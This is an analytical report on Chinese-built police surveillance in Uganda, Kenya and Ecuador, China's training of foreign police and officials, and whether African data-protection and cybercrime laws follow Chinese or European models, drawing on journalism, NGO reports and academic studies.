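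Many retellings of the allegation go beyond what the Journal reported. The newspaper did not find that Huawei's executives in China knew about the help, that the Chinese state had spied on anyone in Africa, or that Huawei's network equipment had made the break-in possible. Feldstein, whom the newspaper briefed before publication, thought the findings suggested that Chinese companies were pushing a surveillance agenda, not just seeking profit. The same facts would also fit a simpler explanation, that engineers did a favour for an important customer who worked nearby.

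Huawei told Francois that in Kenya its job was to install and maintain the technology, while the police decided how to use it under national law. That is a reasonable view for a company that only delivers equipment, but a company whose staff work inside a surveillance unit and solve problems for it is taking part in the policing.

### The cameras after the November 2020 protests

On 18 and 19 November 2020, protests broke out across Uganda after police arrested Wine, who was campaigning for president. According to Amnesty International's *Uganda 2020*, 54 people died, a number the government acknowledged. Nick Opiyo, a human rights lawyer, told Bloomberg that his team had collected post-mortem reports, photographs and testimony pointing to almost three times as many deaths.

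Police confirmed that the Huawei cameras had helped them trace some of the more than 836 people they arrested, according to a Quartz report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Biometric Update's *Ugandan police accused of using facial recognition system to fuel rights abuses* retold this as if the cameras had traced all 836. Neither report establishes whether software matched the faces or officers recognised people in the recordings.

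Some of those arrested may have thrown stones at officers, and police in most countries would use footage to find people who had. But the Ugandan police did not need a judge's approval to do this, as the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice at New York University pointed out, and the forces making the arrests had just shot dozens of people. Opiyo was gathering evidence about those killings when armed officers seized him in a restaurant that December. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him nine months later.

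Bloomberg and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports later found out how the system could track people with no criminal record. At a public science fair in Kampala in 2023, two officers said that if someone was not in the police mugshot files, they could load the person's photograph from the national identity register into the camera system and get a notification when a camera detected that face. A third officer said he had direct access to the identity data and had run searches for friends without a court order. The cameras are concentrated on roads near the homes of leading opposition figures.

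Rosemary Kisembo, the head of the identity authority, replied that police always needed a court order and that the system kept a record of every search. The Auditor General's 2022 report casts doubt on how tightly access was controlled. It found that 67 companies and public bodies had irregular access to the register, and that 41 of them had signed no agreement on how to use it.

A German firm, Mühlbauer, had supplied the identity system under an $80 million contract in 2010. Ugandan MPs later concluded that the government had bypassed its procurement rules, while the company says it followed the law of both countries. Uganda's face searches drew on this German-built register and on Chinese cameras that a British bank had helped to finance. Conditions on Chinese lending alone would not have covered the register or the British financing.

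### The January 2026 election

Uganda voted on 15 January 2026 under an internet blackout, and the authorities declared Museveni the winner of a seventh term. Eight days later the army chief, Museveni's son Muhoozi Kainerugaba, said that the authorities had detained 2,000 opposition supporters and killed 30, according to Reuters' *Uganda detains 2 000 opposition supporters, kills 30 after disputed election* (2026). Amnesty International's *Uganda* (2026) reports that unlawful force likely killed at least 16 people over the first four days.

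It is unclear what the police cameras contributed to those arrests. In 2020 the police volunteered that they were using them, but this time the army took the lead. Soldiers raided Wine's home and switched off its electricity and the home's own CCTV before he escaped into hiding, according to Human Rights Watch's *Uganda post election assault on political opposition* (2026).

By then the state also had a newer way to track people. A Moscow-based company, Joint Stock Company Global Security, has been fitting vehicles with digital number plates and trackers under a $257 million deal. Katumba told MPs that he did not know whether its system was connected to the Huawei network. No published rules govern who may search the location data, for what purpose or how long they may keep it, according to *Uganda is tracking its vehicles, but there's no law that says who can look* (2026), an opinion article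 by the digital rights group Thraets. Parliament is investigating the deal, and its committee chairman has asked how the company got into the police command centre.

### Kenya's data law and the High Court

Kenya's Data Protection Act took effect in November 2019, and the government appointed a Data Protection Commissioner in 2020. Uganda had passed its act earlier in 2019. The two laws are similar on paper, and both make exceptions for national security, but the regulators differ more. Kenya's commissioner can impose fines. According to a report by three digital rights groups, described in Kisakye (2026), *Uganda takes two steps forward, five steps back on digital rights*, Uganda's Personal Data Protection Office lacks sufficient power to fine anyone or compensate victims. Even Uganda's Electoral Commission, which holds voters' personal data, reportedly registered with the office late.

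Kenya's courts enforced privacy rights before its privacy regulator began work. Under the 2010 constitution, anyone may sue in the public interest over a threat to a constitutional right. Human rights groups did so against Huduma Namba, a plan to put every resident's biometric data into one national database. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that the government could go ahead only once it had comprehensive regulations, and barred it from collecting DNA or the GPS coordinates of people's homes.

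The government began issuing the cards anyway, and in October 2021 another High Court judge quashed the roll-out because officials had not first carried out the data protection impact assessment that the 2019 Act requires. The judge required the kind of assessment that the European Commission had declined to conduct for its own projects in Africa. The next government launched a replacement, Maisha Namba, which the courts have suspended and then allowed to resume.

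These rulings concerned an identity register and did not address the police cameras, which went up years before the Act with no assessment of their effect on privacy. The 2021 judge did apply the Act to a scheme that had begun before it came into force, and the same reasoning might apply to the cameras if somebody brought a case. The government would then argue that national security exempts them.

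### Protests and abductions in Kenya, 2024 and 2025

In June 2024 young Kenyans began protesting against a tax bill, and police shot dozens of people dead. Men in plain clothes started taking government critics from streets and homes. The Kenya National Commission on Human Rights, a state body, counted 82 abductions between June and December.

Phones appear to have mattered more than cameras. In October 2024 the *Nation*, a Kenyan newspaper, reported that police had been tracking suspects through call and location data from Safaricom, often without a court order. Safaricom denied this and said it shared customers' data only as the law required. Phone data can show where people sleep even when they have gone to stay with relatives in the countryside, out of range of a network of 1,800 cameras in two cities.

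The allegation is more awkward because Safaricom both built the police camera network and holds the phone records of most Kenyans. The systems are separate, and the police alone control the camera network, according to The Fast Mode's *Safaricom secures contract from Government of Kenya to build security surveillance system*. But Safaricom depends on the state for spectrum and waited years for payment from it, so it is not in a strong position to refuse a police request.

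On 31 December 2024 Kenya's High Court ordered the release of several young men who had vanished after mocking President William Ruto online. The following week, some of them reappeared in different towns on the same day. The abductors have largely escaped punishment. In June 2025 Albert Ojwang, a blogger whom police had arrested over posts about a senior officer, died in a Nairobi police station, and the police oversight authority found that someone had tampered with the station's cameras. His death helped start a new round of protests.

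### What Western donors gave and asked for

Western governments continued to support both forces during these years, mainly with counterterrorism training and equipment, and the United States supplied border systems to both countries. The most general American condition is the Leahy law, which bars help to any foreign security unit credibly accused of gross human rights violations, which in practice means killing, torture, rape and enforced disappearance. The law could apply to a Kenyan unit that abducts people, but reading an opponent's messages or putting a critic's face on a watchlist does not meet the definition.

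Donors penalised Uganda for reasons other than surveillance. In 2014 the United States ended a $2.4 million community policing programme because of an anti-homosexuality law. After Museveni signed a harsher one in 2023, the World Bank stopped new lending to Uganda for almost two years, and the United States restricted officials' visas and removed the country from a trade scheme. In 2024 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Anita Among, the speaker of parliament, for corruption. The sanctions did not cite an investigation, prompted by Among, in which officials tracked the phone records and movements of a journalist, Agather Atuhaire, without a court order.

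According to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026: Uganda* (2026), the penalties changed little about Ugandan policing, and by 2025 Uganda had agreed to a US request to accept citizens of other countries deported from the United States.

Kenya faced less pressure still. It was leading a police mission in Haiti that the United States largely paid for, and Washington named it a major non-NATO ally on 24 June 2024, the day before police shot protesters outside parliament. The United States warned African governments about Chinese technology, but CSIS considers the $350–450 million Washington offered for digital projects across the continent too small to compete. No one offered these governments a Western system with privacy rules to replace their Huawei cameras.

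### Why the outcomes differ

Donor conditions do not explain the contrast, since donors asked neither country to limit surveillance. The courts explain a good part of it. Ugandan judges have also ruled against the government, but the effect of a ruling depends on whether the president can get parliament to override it. Uganda's Supreme Court banned military trials of civilians on 31 January 2025, and by June President Museveni had signed a law that brought them back. Kenya's government has delayed, appealed and restarted its identity scheme under a new name, but it had to argue its case in court each time.

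The press also matters. Kenyan newspapers broke the news of the 2014 contract, which led to the parliamentary inquiry, while the most damaging accounts of Uganda's surveillance came from American newsrooms. Uganda's media regulator suspended a radio station in March 2025 for reporting allegations of vote-rigging in a by-election, and security forces reportedly beat at least 18 journalists covering the by-election. Still, Uganda's Auditor General exposed the loose access to the identity register, and MPs have questioned ministers in public about the Russian trackers.

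Some of the apparent difference may come from what each police force has made public. Uganda's police boasted of using the cameras against protesters, and officers showed off the face alerts to reporters. If Kenyan police used their cameras the same way but kept quiet about it, the public record would look just as it does now. The two states have also co-operated. In November 2024 men seized the Ugandan opposition leader Kizza Besigye in Nairobi, and four days later he was before a military court in Kampala.

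Neither country has a dedicated law on cameras in public places, and ordinary corruption at the command centres looks much the same in both. In 2016 a Kenyan newspaper reported that a senior traffic officer in the Nairobi centre had helped an auctioneer find the cars of loan defaulters, which resembles the Ugandan officer's searches for friends. Courts are badly placed to stop this. Kenyans could sue over Huduma Namba because officials came to take their fingerprints, but a driver whose car an officer looks up as a favour will probably never know about the search.

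## China's police training and legal seminars for foreign officials

Uganda and Kenya did not have to change any laws to get their Huawei cameras, but a supplier that sets no legal conditions can still influence policing by training officers. China trains thousands of foreign police officers a year and runs seminars on Chinese government for other officials. Critics argue that these courses spread Chinese methods of political control and that some African governments have copied Chinese internet laws.

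### Non-interference and the Global Security Initiative

Non-interference is the principle that states should stay out of each other's internal affairs, including the choice of political system. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, applies this principle to policing. In it, China offers law enforcement cooperation "on the basis of respecting each country's sovereignty" and training for officers who are "responsive to their countries' security needs". The recipient government therefore decides what counts as a threat.

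China has run counterterrorism courses for Myanmar's security forces since 2019 and has accepted the military's description of Rohingya Muslims, a persecuted minority, as terrorists, according to *China's Foreign Police Training* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025).

President Xi Jinping announced the Global Security Initiative, a Chinese framework for international security, in April 2022. Two years later, the political scientist Fravel judged it "both broad and vague", probably by design. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025), in *A New World Cop on the Beat?*, trace it to a doctrine Xi set out in 2014, which puts political security first. Political security chiefly means protecting Communist Party rule, so the police do much of the initiative's diplomacy. In 2023 the police minister, Wang Xiaohong, had at least 40 meetings or other exchanges with senior foreign counterparts, while China's military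 conducted or hosted about 25 senior-level visits.

### The Lianyungang forum

The police ministry held its first forum in the eastern port of Lianyungang in 2015, for 12 Eurasian countries along a rail route that China wanted to protect. It relaunched the event in 2022 as the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum. The formal organiser is now the China Friendship Association, a nominally non-governmental body that some researchers allege is a front for the ministry's intelligence work.

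The 2026 forum opened on 9 September. *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会凝聚治理合力*, a report by the state news agency Xinhua, puts attendance at more than 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organisations (李 and 朱, 2026). The 2025 forum drew nearly 2,000 people from 120, according to China's State Council (2025). Interpol's president and the UN's head of peacekeeping both spoke in 2026, so the forum is not limited to China's allies.

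Visiting ministers can discuss training, equipment and politics in the same week. In 2024 the police ministry added a technology fair to the forum, with 45 Chinese surveillance, forensics and policing companies, and the 2026 fair was the third. On the opening day, Wang told Vietnam's police minister that China wanted the two countries to safeguard political security together (董 and 朱, 2026, *全球公共安全合作论坛（连云港）2026年大会举行 王小洪出席并致辞*, Xinhua). Smaller meetings around the forum produce joint statements and proposed standards, but Greitens and colleagues note that the organisers do not publish the texts or the signatories' names.

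### How many officers China trains

China filled more than 3,000 training places on over 150 courses between the September 2025 forum and the end of August 2026, according to *黄海之滨再启新程 共塑全球公共安全* (2026) in Legal Daily, an official newspaper. The Chinese term refers to attendances, so an officer who took two courses is counted twice. Arab News reported that in September 2024 Wang said China had trained 2,700 officers in the previous year and promised to train 3,000 in the next.

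Outsiders can confirm only part of the reported training. Greitens and colleagues searched for courses held between 2000 and 2025 and found 863, with participants from 138 countries. They could verify 12,024 trainees, but many records give no headcount. If those courses were of average size, the total would be just over 20,000. For the year in which Wang reported 2,700 trainees, they could confirm about a third of that number.

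Either Chinese institutions missed their targets or they did not publicise all their courses. There is some evidence of secrecy. In 2022 an instructor at Xinjiang Police College recommended confidentiality rules for foreign trainees because "anti-China forces" might exploit sensitive material. The latest official figure is plausible, since it implies about 20 people per course, and most courses in the researchers' data had between 10 and 30.

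### What the courses contain

A typical police course lasts two or three weeks at a Chinese police college. It opens with lectures on China's "national conditions" and police system, moves on to a specialist subject, and often ends with a trip to see police technology in another part of the country. Trainees may also practise tai chi, and they regularly receive a copy of Xi's collected speeches.

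Greitens and colleagues sorted the courses by subject. The numbers are minimums.

| Subject | Courses | Typical content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General police work | 246 | Often unspecified |
| Criminal investigation | 172 | Drugs in more than half, online fraud |
| Skills and tactics | 132 | Forensic science, combat, Chinese language |
| Counterterrorism | 77 | Neighbourhood monitoring, online surveillance |
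| Guarding places and events | 65 | Large events, railways, safe-city systems |
| Borders and immigration | 57 | Document checks, face recognition |
| Public order and protecting leaders | 53 | Riot control, presidential guards |
| International cooperation | 41 | Extradition, UN peacekeeping |

Most of the equipment training covers ordinary police skills, such as analysing DNA, checking passports and extracting evidence from devices, which officers could use under almost any legal system. Some courses teach the use of safe-city systems, and companies take part in these. ZTE, for example, supplied speakers for seminars in Shenzhen in 2022 and 2023 on camera networks for developing countries. The data exclude training that Huawei and other companies give their own customers, so the total amount of surveillance training must be higher than they show.

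Legal instruction mostly covers Chinese law. A 2019 drug course at Yunnan Police College covered both China's anti-drug legislation and police drones. A 2024 course for Pakistani officers in Xinjiang covered counterterrorism law, the governance of cyberspace, and China's "preventive counter-terrorism struggle in Xinjiang and its effectiveness". A trainee might conclude that police should identify potential extremists before they commit a crime, but this is different from getting help to draft a bill.

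Few of the courses are explicitly about political control. About 6 per cent cover public order and the protection of leaders, including a few on epidemics and disasters. But this category also includes "stability maintenance", the Chinese term for preventing and suppressing protest, which the 246 general courses may also touch on. China's paramilitary police trained Cuba's Black Berets, a unit notorious for suppressing dissent, in sniping and riot control. In the Central African Republic, China's police ministry trained hundreds of presidential guards in firearms and interrogation.

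The Commerce Ministry's seminars are more openly political. The Atlantic Council's *A Global South with Chinese characteristics* analysed the ministry's plans for 795 online seminars in 2021 and 2022, with 21,123 participants. The subjects included media policy, ethnic minorities and smart cities, and even courses on beekeeping began with Communist Party principles. The study classed about a quarter of the seminars as "clearly authoritarian", meaning they taught practices such as state control of the media. This classification was based on course outlines, not the lecture texts.

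### Who attends and who pays

Police courses usually take officers from a single country. Australia and Western European countries have mostly sent one or two officers at a time to learn Chinese for liaison work, so counting them among the 138 countries makes the programme look more uniform than it is. The Chinese embassy chooses whom to invite to the Commerce Ministry's seminars, and the police attaché handles invitations to law enforcement seminars. Most participants must first write a report on their country's work in the field and its foreign partners, which gives China useful intelligence even if they ignore the lectures.

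China pays for much of this training from public funds. Legal Daily lists the police ministry, the national aid agency, local police forces and a policing centre for the Mekong countries as sources of support. The police ministry also funds degree places for small groups of foreign officers. The training is therefore aid that does not have to be repaid, unlike the tied loans that paid for camera networks in Ghana and Nigeria.

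### China's account of the training

Chinese officials describe the courses as practical help that other governments have asked for. Wang said in 2024 that China would also send police advisers to help countries "quickly and effectively improve their law enforcement capabilities". Legal Daily describes the training together with joint operations against telephone and online fraud. These include the clearing of fraud compounds in Myanmar, Cambodia's return of more than 10,000 gambling and fraud suspects to China, and a 2026 operation with American and Emirati police that led to 276 arrests. Global Times' *Foreign officials highlight China’s growing role in global public security cooperation* (2026) reports similar praise from foreign officials at the forum, but Global Times is a state newspaper and chose whom to quote.

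Much of this account is fair, since fraud gangs and drug traffickers do cross borders and a poor police force may have few other offers of forensic training. China's police university is also accredited to train officers for UN peacekeeping missions. But the courses are also meant as publicity. An article in the university's journal recommended using foreign police training to "actively promote a positive image of the Chinese police".

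Jili notes that studies of Chinese mining, manufacturing and telecoms projects in Africa give little evidence that China favours any particular model of government, and that domestic politics shapes Chinese aid and investment. Those studies did not cover police colleges, where lecturers present Chinese methods as a success. The Atlantic Council study did not try to measure the training's effects, such as whether trainees adopt these methods, and Greitens and colleagues call the impact "largely unknown".

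### Testing the claim that African laws copy China's

Claims about legislation are easier to test because the texts are public. The Diplomat's *How China Exports Repression to Africa* (2019) argued that Tanzania's closer relationship with China had produced several laws that "mimic those found in China". CIPESA's *Is Foreign Malign Influence Inspiring Digital Authoritarianism in Uganda?* (2024), a summary of a policy brief by an African digital rights group, is more cautious. It suggests that China "arguably inspired" some Ugandan laws and practices, but describes claims of Chinese influence on African laws as "often anecdotal and inconclusive". It adds that such claims tend to assume that African governments cannot devise systems of their own.

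Three kinds of evidence would support a claim of copying:

- Records of Chinese advisers helping to draft the law.
- Unusual wording or provisions that appear in Chinese law and not in other likely models.
- A date after the Chinese law, preferably soon after the drafters had attended a Chinese course.

Similar wording alone is weak evidence of Chinese influence on an African law. Guarini Global's *China's Influence in Global Data Governance Explained* notes that China's personal information law partly follows the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). An African law could therefore resemble both.

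The African Union's Malabo Convention, adopted in 2014 and in force since June 2023, is the main regional model for data protection. These are the differences that matter most for surveillance:

| | China | EU | Malabo Convention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main basis | National security and individual rights | Individual rights | Individual rights, alongside state prerogatives and community rights |
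| Sending data abroad | Local storage or a government security review in many cases | Allowed with adequate protection or other safeguards | Outside the African Union, generally needs adequate protection |
| Regulator | Government departments | Independent authority | Independent authority |
| Police and security data | Broad state access | Separate police rules; national security left to member states | Covered, with exceptions set by other laws |

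Tanzania's 2015 Cybercrimes Act has well-documented European and regional origins. In 2013 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, ran a project with the European Commission to help African countries write such laws, which ITU says African regional organisations and regulators had requested. The workshop programme on ITU's *United Republic of Tanzania* page includes a March 2013 session in Dar es Salaam on a draft computer crime bill.

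Tanzania's finished act shares much of its structure with the model law of the Southern African Development Community (SADC), including the unusual offences of "illegal remaining" in a computer system and "data espionage". MISA's *Cybersecurity and Cybercrime*, a study by a southern African press freedom group, calls the Tanzanian legislation "clearly premised" on the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's cybercrime treaty. China passed its Cybersecurity Law in November 2016, more than a year after Tanzania's act.

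The act also punishes publishing false information, which is not an offence in the SADC model. China punishes online rumours too, but British colonial governments had left "false news" offences in African penal codes long before. Courts struck down Uganda's in 2004 and Zambia's in 2014. Tanzania's 2018 rules on online content, which required bloggers to get licences and internet cafés to install cameras, look closer to Chinese practice. The year before, a Tanzanian deputy minister had praised China for replacing foreign social media. The similarity and the minister's praise suggest admiration, but they are not evidence that China drafted the rules.

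The same project brought legal experts to Harare, Zimbabwe, in July 2013. *Overview of Draft Zimbabwe Computer Crime and Cybercrime Bill* (Tembo, 2013) presented one draft, and *Presentation on Zimbabwe Data Protection Bill* (Chetty, 2013) explained another, with rights for individuals and duties for those who hold their data. Zimbabwe combined the two subjects in a 2021 act. The act kept the basic European structure but made the telecoms regulator the data protection authority and added an offence of sending harmful false messages. A government that wanted to control its critics could have made both changes without any foreign example.

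**Zambia.** The ITU's *Key Performance Indicator (KPI)* (2013) lists its help with Zambia's cybercrime and data protection laws as 100 per cent complete, though Zambia did not pass its Data Protection Act until 2021. The act gives people European-style rights, but it also requires organisations to store personal data in Zambia. The minister can allow exceptions, but not for sensitive data. The storage rule is the best candidate for Chinese influence in the three countries, since China's 2016 law has one too. But Russia adopted one in 2014, and a government might want local storage simply to make data easier for its own police to obtain.

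All three kinds of evidence therefore suggest that Tanzania's cybercrime act drew on European and regional models. Records of drafting help and the structure of the laws suggest the same for Zambia and Zimbabwe, though later influences could have shaped those laws during the long delay. The published case for Chinese authorship rests mainly on resemblance, general reports of advice, and officials' visits. Matching lists of trainees to the people who drafted each bill would be a better test.

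### European data laws and Chinese cameras

The European pattern extends well beyond these countries. *The Brussels effect in Africa* (Ferracane, González and van der Marel, 2025) divides rules on data transfers into open, conditional and control models, associated with the United States, the EU and China respectively. In an earlier draft covering 54 countries, Ferracane and colleagues found that most had followed the EU in their rules on transfers and domestic data protection, though several had added stricter, Chinese-style transfer rules.

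Trade gives governments a reason to do so, because companies can receive Europeans' data more easily in a country with comparable protection. In *Is the Brussels Effect Creating a New Legal Order in Africa*, Boshe and Goberna Caride say Kenya's 2019 act closely resembles the GDPR in structure and content. They also note that national laws have not adopted the Malabo Convention's requirement to recognise the rights of local communities, which suggests that drafters looked to Europe more than to the African treaty.

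Their list of African countries with data protection laws or regulations includes all but one (Mozambique) of the 11 countries in the 2026 surveillance spending study, all of which have Chinese equipment. Yet the study found that none of the 11 had a law that adequately limited camera surveillance. Both findings can be true because European-style laws often make broad exceptions for crime and national security, as Nigeria's does. A government can therefore pass one to reassure investors with little effect on its police command centre.

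Chinese influence on those command centres may not need legislation. *The Beijing Effect*, a study based partly on four years of fieldwork in one country, finds that China's influence on data governance comes mainly from its technology companies, through the networks and data centres they build. A supplier of police cameras could have a similar influence through its default settings, manuals and on-site engineers. Governments rarely publish the operating rules for these systems, and until they do, nobody can compare those rules with Chinese police practice as closely as lawyers can compare statutes.

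## Ecuador: ECU 911, from Chinese loans to American security cooperation

Chinese police courses last a few weeks, but a Chinese company that builds and maintains a surveillance network can influence it for years. CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics company, did this in Ecuador, where from 2011 it built ECU 911, a system that combines the national emergency phone line with several thousand street cameras. The cameras stayed in use when Ecuador's presidents later moved closer to the United States, so Ecuador is a useful test of whether a new foreign partner changes the rules for surveillance or only the supplier.

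ECU 911 does more than a typical safe city. Police, firefighters, health workers and traffic officers share its control rooms, where operators take emergency calls and watch surveillance video. Between 2012 and 2016 it received about 62 million calls, about 10 million of them for emergencies that needed a response.

### Why Ecuador chose a Chinese system

Ecuador had few public cameras before ECU 911, with 136 in Quito in 2008 and 205 in Guayaquil in 2005. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane (2023), in *La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad*, traced the project through interviews with five officials who had designed, run or used it. In 2008 President Rafael Correa's government sent a commission to study systems in several countries, including Argentina, Spain, the United States and China. The officials liked the one Beijing had used for the Olympics. China offered to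 finance something similar on condition that CEIEC built it.

Correa opened the first centre, near Guayaquil, in February 2012, and the network grew to 16 centres. It had about 4,600 cameras in 2016 and more than 6,600 by 2021, according to Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026). In November 2026 it had just over 6,000 (Clavijo, *Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral*, 2026), so the number of cameras has not grown since 2021.

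The officials said they had copied British practice for the cameras and American practice for the emergency line. Britain's College of Policing sent specialists in 2014 to train the camera operators. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane conclude that China did not impose an authoritarian model on Ecuador. Their interviews are good evidence of who started the project but weaker evidence of how the authorities used it, because most interviewees had been responsible for the project.

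*The Chinese Surveillance State in Latin America?*, a study of Argentina and Ecuador by Vila Seoane and Álvarez Velasco, argues that governments chose Chinese suppliers because they were cheaper, not out of political sympathy. Price and politics are hard to separate in Ecuador, because Correa had defaulted on some foreign bonds in 2008 and closed an American military base at Manta in 2009, which left him with few lenders besides China.

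### The loan and the oil

AidData's *CDB provides $240 million loan to set up security service ECU 911* lists a fixed interest rate of 7.159 per cent over eight years, with a two-year grace period. The grant element is just under 10 per cent, against nearly 50 per cent for Ghana's camera loan, so China lent to Ecuador on terms much closer to the market's. AidData infers these terms from a $2.05 billion loan that China Development Bank, another state bank, made to Ecuador in 2011, which it thinks was the source of the money.

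Ecuador secured the larger loan with oil:

1. Petroecuador, the state oil company, had to sell at least 72,000 barrels a day to PetroChina, a Chinese state company, at a price linked to the American benchmark.
2. PetroChina paid the money into an account that Petroecuador held with China Development Bank.
3. Petroecuador had to keep at least 130 per cent of each quarter's repayment in that account.

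PetroChina paid for the oil, so Ecuador was not simply trading it for cameras. At 2012 prices the sales were worth roughly $2.5 billion a year, more than the whole loan. The arrangement gave the bank cash to fall back on if Ecuador stopped paying, which the bank did not have in Ghana. ECU 911 accounted for only about 12 per cent of the borrowing, although critics often describe the oil deal as the price of the cameras.

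According to AidData, China's embassy also agreed in 2015 to donate $15.4 million worth of goods, and the 2017 delivery included about 450 cameras and 14 servers, with training for Ecuadorian technicians. AidData records that a further $10 million paid for a laboratory at the Quito headquarters, which CEIEC built in six weeks and President Xi Jinping opened during his visit in November 2016.

CEIEC was the main contractor. Huawei supplied many of the cameras, but its recorded direct sales to ECU 911 were only about $700,000 in 2014 and $900,000 over the next two years. The published terms cover the contractor, the oil and the repayments, but contain nothing on privacy or limits on use. Ecuador had no general data protection law at the time.

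### Dependence on CEIEC

CEIEC wrote the software that runs the control rooms. Officials told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the company had handed over the source code, which in principle let Ecuador develop the system alone. But Ecuadorian technicians never changed the code themselves. They asked CEIEC to make each modification and supervised its staff during the work.

The support contract ended in December 2018, and Ecuador did not renew it because officials thought CEIEC had raised its price arbitrarily. In November 2020 the United States imposed sanctions on CEIEC, accusing it of helping Venezuela's government undermine democracy. This made a new contract harder to negotiate, since Ecuador uses the US dollar. One official said upgrading without CEIEC would mean replacing all the equipment, which was possible but extremely expensive. In May 2021 a member of the National Assembly,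 Pamela Aguirre, said about 1,000 cameras were past their useful life.

CEIEC sold similar systems to the governments of Bolivia and Venezuela. Bolivia's BOL-110 also links cameras to emergency services. Venezuela's network has about 30,000 cameras, several times as many as Ecuador's, and CEIEC built a separate security system for Venezuelan prisons.

### Video for the intelligence agency

In April 2019 the New York Times reported that ECU 911's video went to Ecuador's domestic intelligence agency, Senain, as well as to the police. Under Correa, Senain had a record of following and intimidating his opponents. Officers in the control rooms reviewed the footage by eye, so this part of the system did not use AI.

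Global Voices, an international network of writers and activists, describes a "mirror system" between ECU 911 and Senain. ECU 911's former director called its chain of custody for recordings and its confidentiality protocol for emergency calls guarantees against misuse. A chain of custody helps when a prosecutor asks for a recording, but it does not prevent misuse if an intelligence officer can watch the same footage in another building.

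Lenín Moreno, who had succeeded Correa in 2017 and then broken with him, responded that the previous government had used ECU 911 "perversely" to spy on its opponents. An intelligence official interviewed in 2022 gave a different account. She acknowledged that the agency had access to the video but said it rarely used it because the pictures gave no strategic information. The agency used Watson, an AI product of the American company IBM, for daily analysis.

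Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane argue that the newspaper repeated Moreno's side of a political feud, since its reporters interviewed nobody linked to Correa's government, and that it ignored the public's demand for protection from crime. These are fair criticisms of how the newspaper explained the system's origins. But their own interview supports the newspaper's central finding, that the intelligence agency could see the video.

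There is less evidence that the cameras led to harm against particular people. In Global Voices' *We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador* (2022), the activist Anaís Córdova says the authorities used video and phone sensors to locate environmental campaigners, especially those close to a group opposed to oil drilling in the Yasuní rainforest. She cites news reports but no court case. Allegations against Senain led only to closed sessions of a National Assembly committee, and the attorney general did not open an investigation on his own initiative.

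In March 2018 Moreno announced that he would abolish Senain, saying that it cost too much and had spied on politicians and journalists. He replaced it with a Centre for Strategic Intelligence, but LatinNews judged in *Ecuador terminates then resuscitates intelligence agency* that Senain would remain "in all but name". A year later the New York Times found that the intelligence service was still receiving video from ECU 911.

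### Cameras and the rise in homicides

Ecuador's statistics institute reported that crime had fallen by 11.8 per cent between the start of ECU 911 and January 2018. A Chinese account, *Chinese technology improves Ecuador's emergency reaction capability*, credits the system with lifting the country from 11th to 4th in a regional security ranking between 2011 and 2015. Both claims compare Ecuador before and after, but not with a similar place that had no cameras. Homicides had begun to fall before the first centre opened, and the government was also raising police pay and persuading street gangs to become legal associations.

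The trend then reversed, and Ecuador's homicide rate rose from about six per 100,000 people in 2017 to 44.5 in 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. A later edition, the service's *Ecuador*, reports that the country had the highest rate in South America in both 2023 and 2024. During this roughly sevenfold rise, the network had more cameras than it did when crime was falling.

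The rise in homicides does not show that the cameras prevented no crime, since homicides might have risen further without them. Criminal groups reportedly ran their operations from inside prisons and had infiltrated public institutions, and street cameras can do little about either. Many of the cameras were also ageing, and TechNode's *China faces criticism for surveillance systems sold to Ecuador* (2019), summarising the newspaper's findings, mentions too few cameras and too few staff to watch them. But anyone who credits ECU 911 with the earlier fall in homicides has to explain why it did not prevent the rise. It more likely had little effect on homicides in either period.

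The case for the emergency service is stronger. Belt and Road Portal's *ECU911 System in Ecuador*, a Chinese government page, says operators dispatch help within three minutes in more than 87 per cent of cases. China has an interest in reporting a good figure, but a European association for emergency numbers certified the service in 2016. Nearly all the Ecuadorian officials interviewed valued the service, particularly after that year's earthquake. This helps explain why presidents who criticised Correa's surveillance kept the system.

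### The return to Washington

In 2018 Moreno allowed American military operations in Ecuador again, but he also brought the country into the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending abroad. In 2021 the United States agreed to provide $3.5 billion in financing if Ecuador kept Huawei out of its 5G network. This is the clearest condition on technology in Ecuador's dealings with either country. It excluded one supplier but did not limit what the government could do to its citizens.

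American criticism of ECU 911 has a similar emphasis. *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, published in the US Southern Command's magazine *Diálogo Américas*, includes the heading "China has eyes on Ecuador". But the Ecuadorian agencies that received the pictures had more immediate reasons than China to watch Ecuadorians.

Ecuador passed a general data protection law in May 2021 in response to a domestic data exposure. In 2019 researchers had found personal records covering almost the whole population on an unsecured server. The law exempts most data that the authorities hold for criminal investigations, although they must still respect basic principles such as necessity and proportionality.

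Cooperation with the United States grew quickly under Daniel Noboa, who became president in November 2023 and declared an "internal armed conflict" with criminal gangs two months later. An agreement on the legal status of American military personnel took effect in early 2024. In September 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised nearly $20 million in security aid, including $6 million for drones.

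On 31 July 2025, Noboa's government and the US homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, signed the agreement most relevant to surveillance, a deal to share information on suspected criminals. Biometric Update's *US signs biometric data sharing agreements with Chile and Ecuador* reports that it covers the fingerprints, iris scans and face images of flagged people. The arrangement resembles BITMAP, the American programme for collecting biometrics abroad. The deal also provides for liaison officers, including an Ecuadorian police officer at US Customs and Border Protection, according to The Cuenca Dispatch's *Ecuador and U.S. Strengthen Security Ties with New Agreement* (2025).

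Mike Fitzpatrick, a former US ambassador to Ecuador, told the Latin America Advisor that the posting would improve the speed and quality of shared information. That is a reasonable hope, since gangs operate across borders. Privacy advocates have complained that earlier American biometric agreements, particularly in Central America, lacked transparency. If one government flags a person by mistake, that person may now have trouble in both countries.

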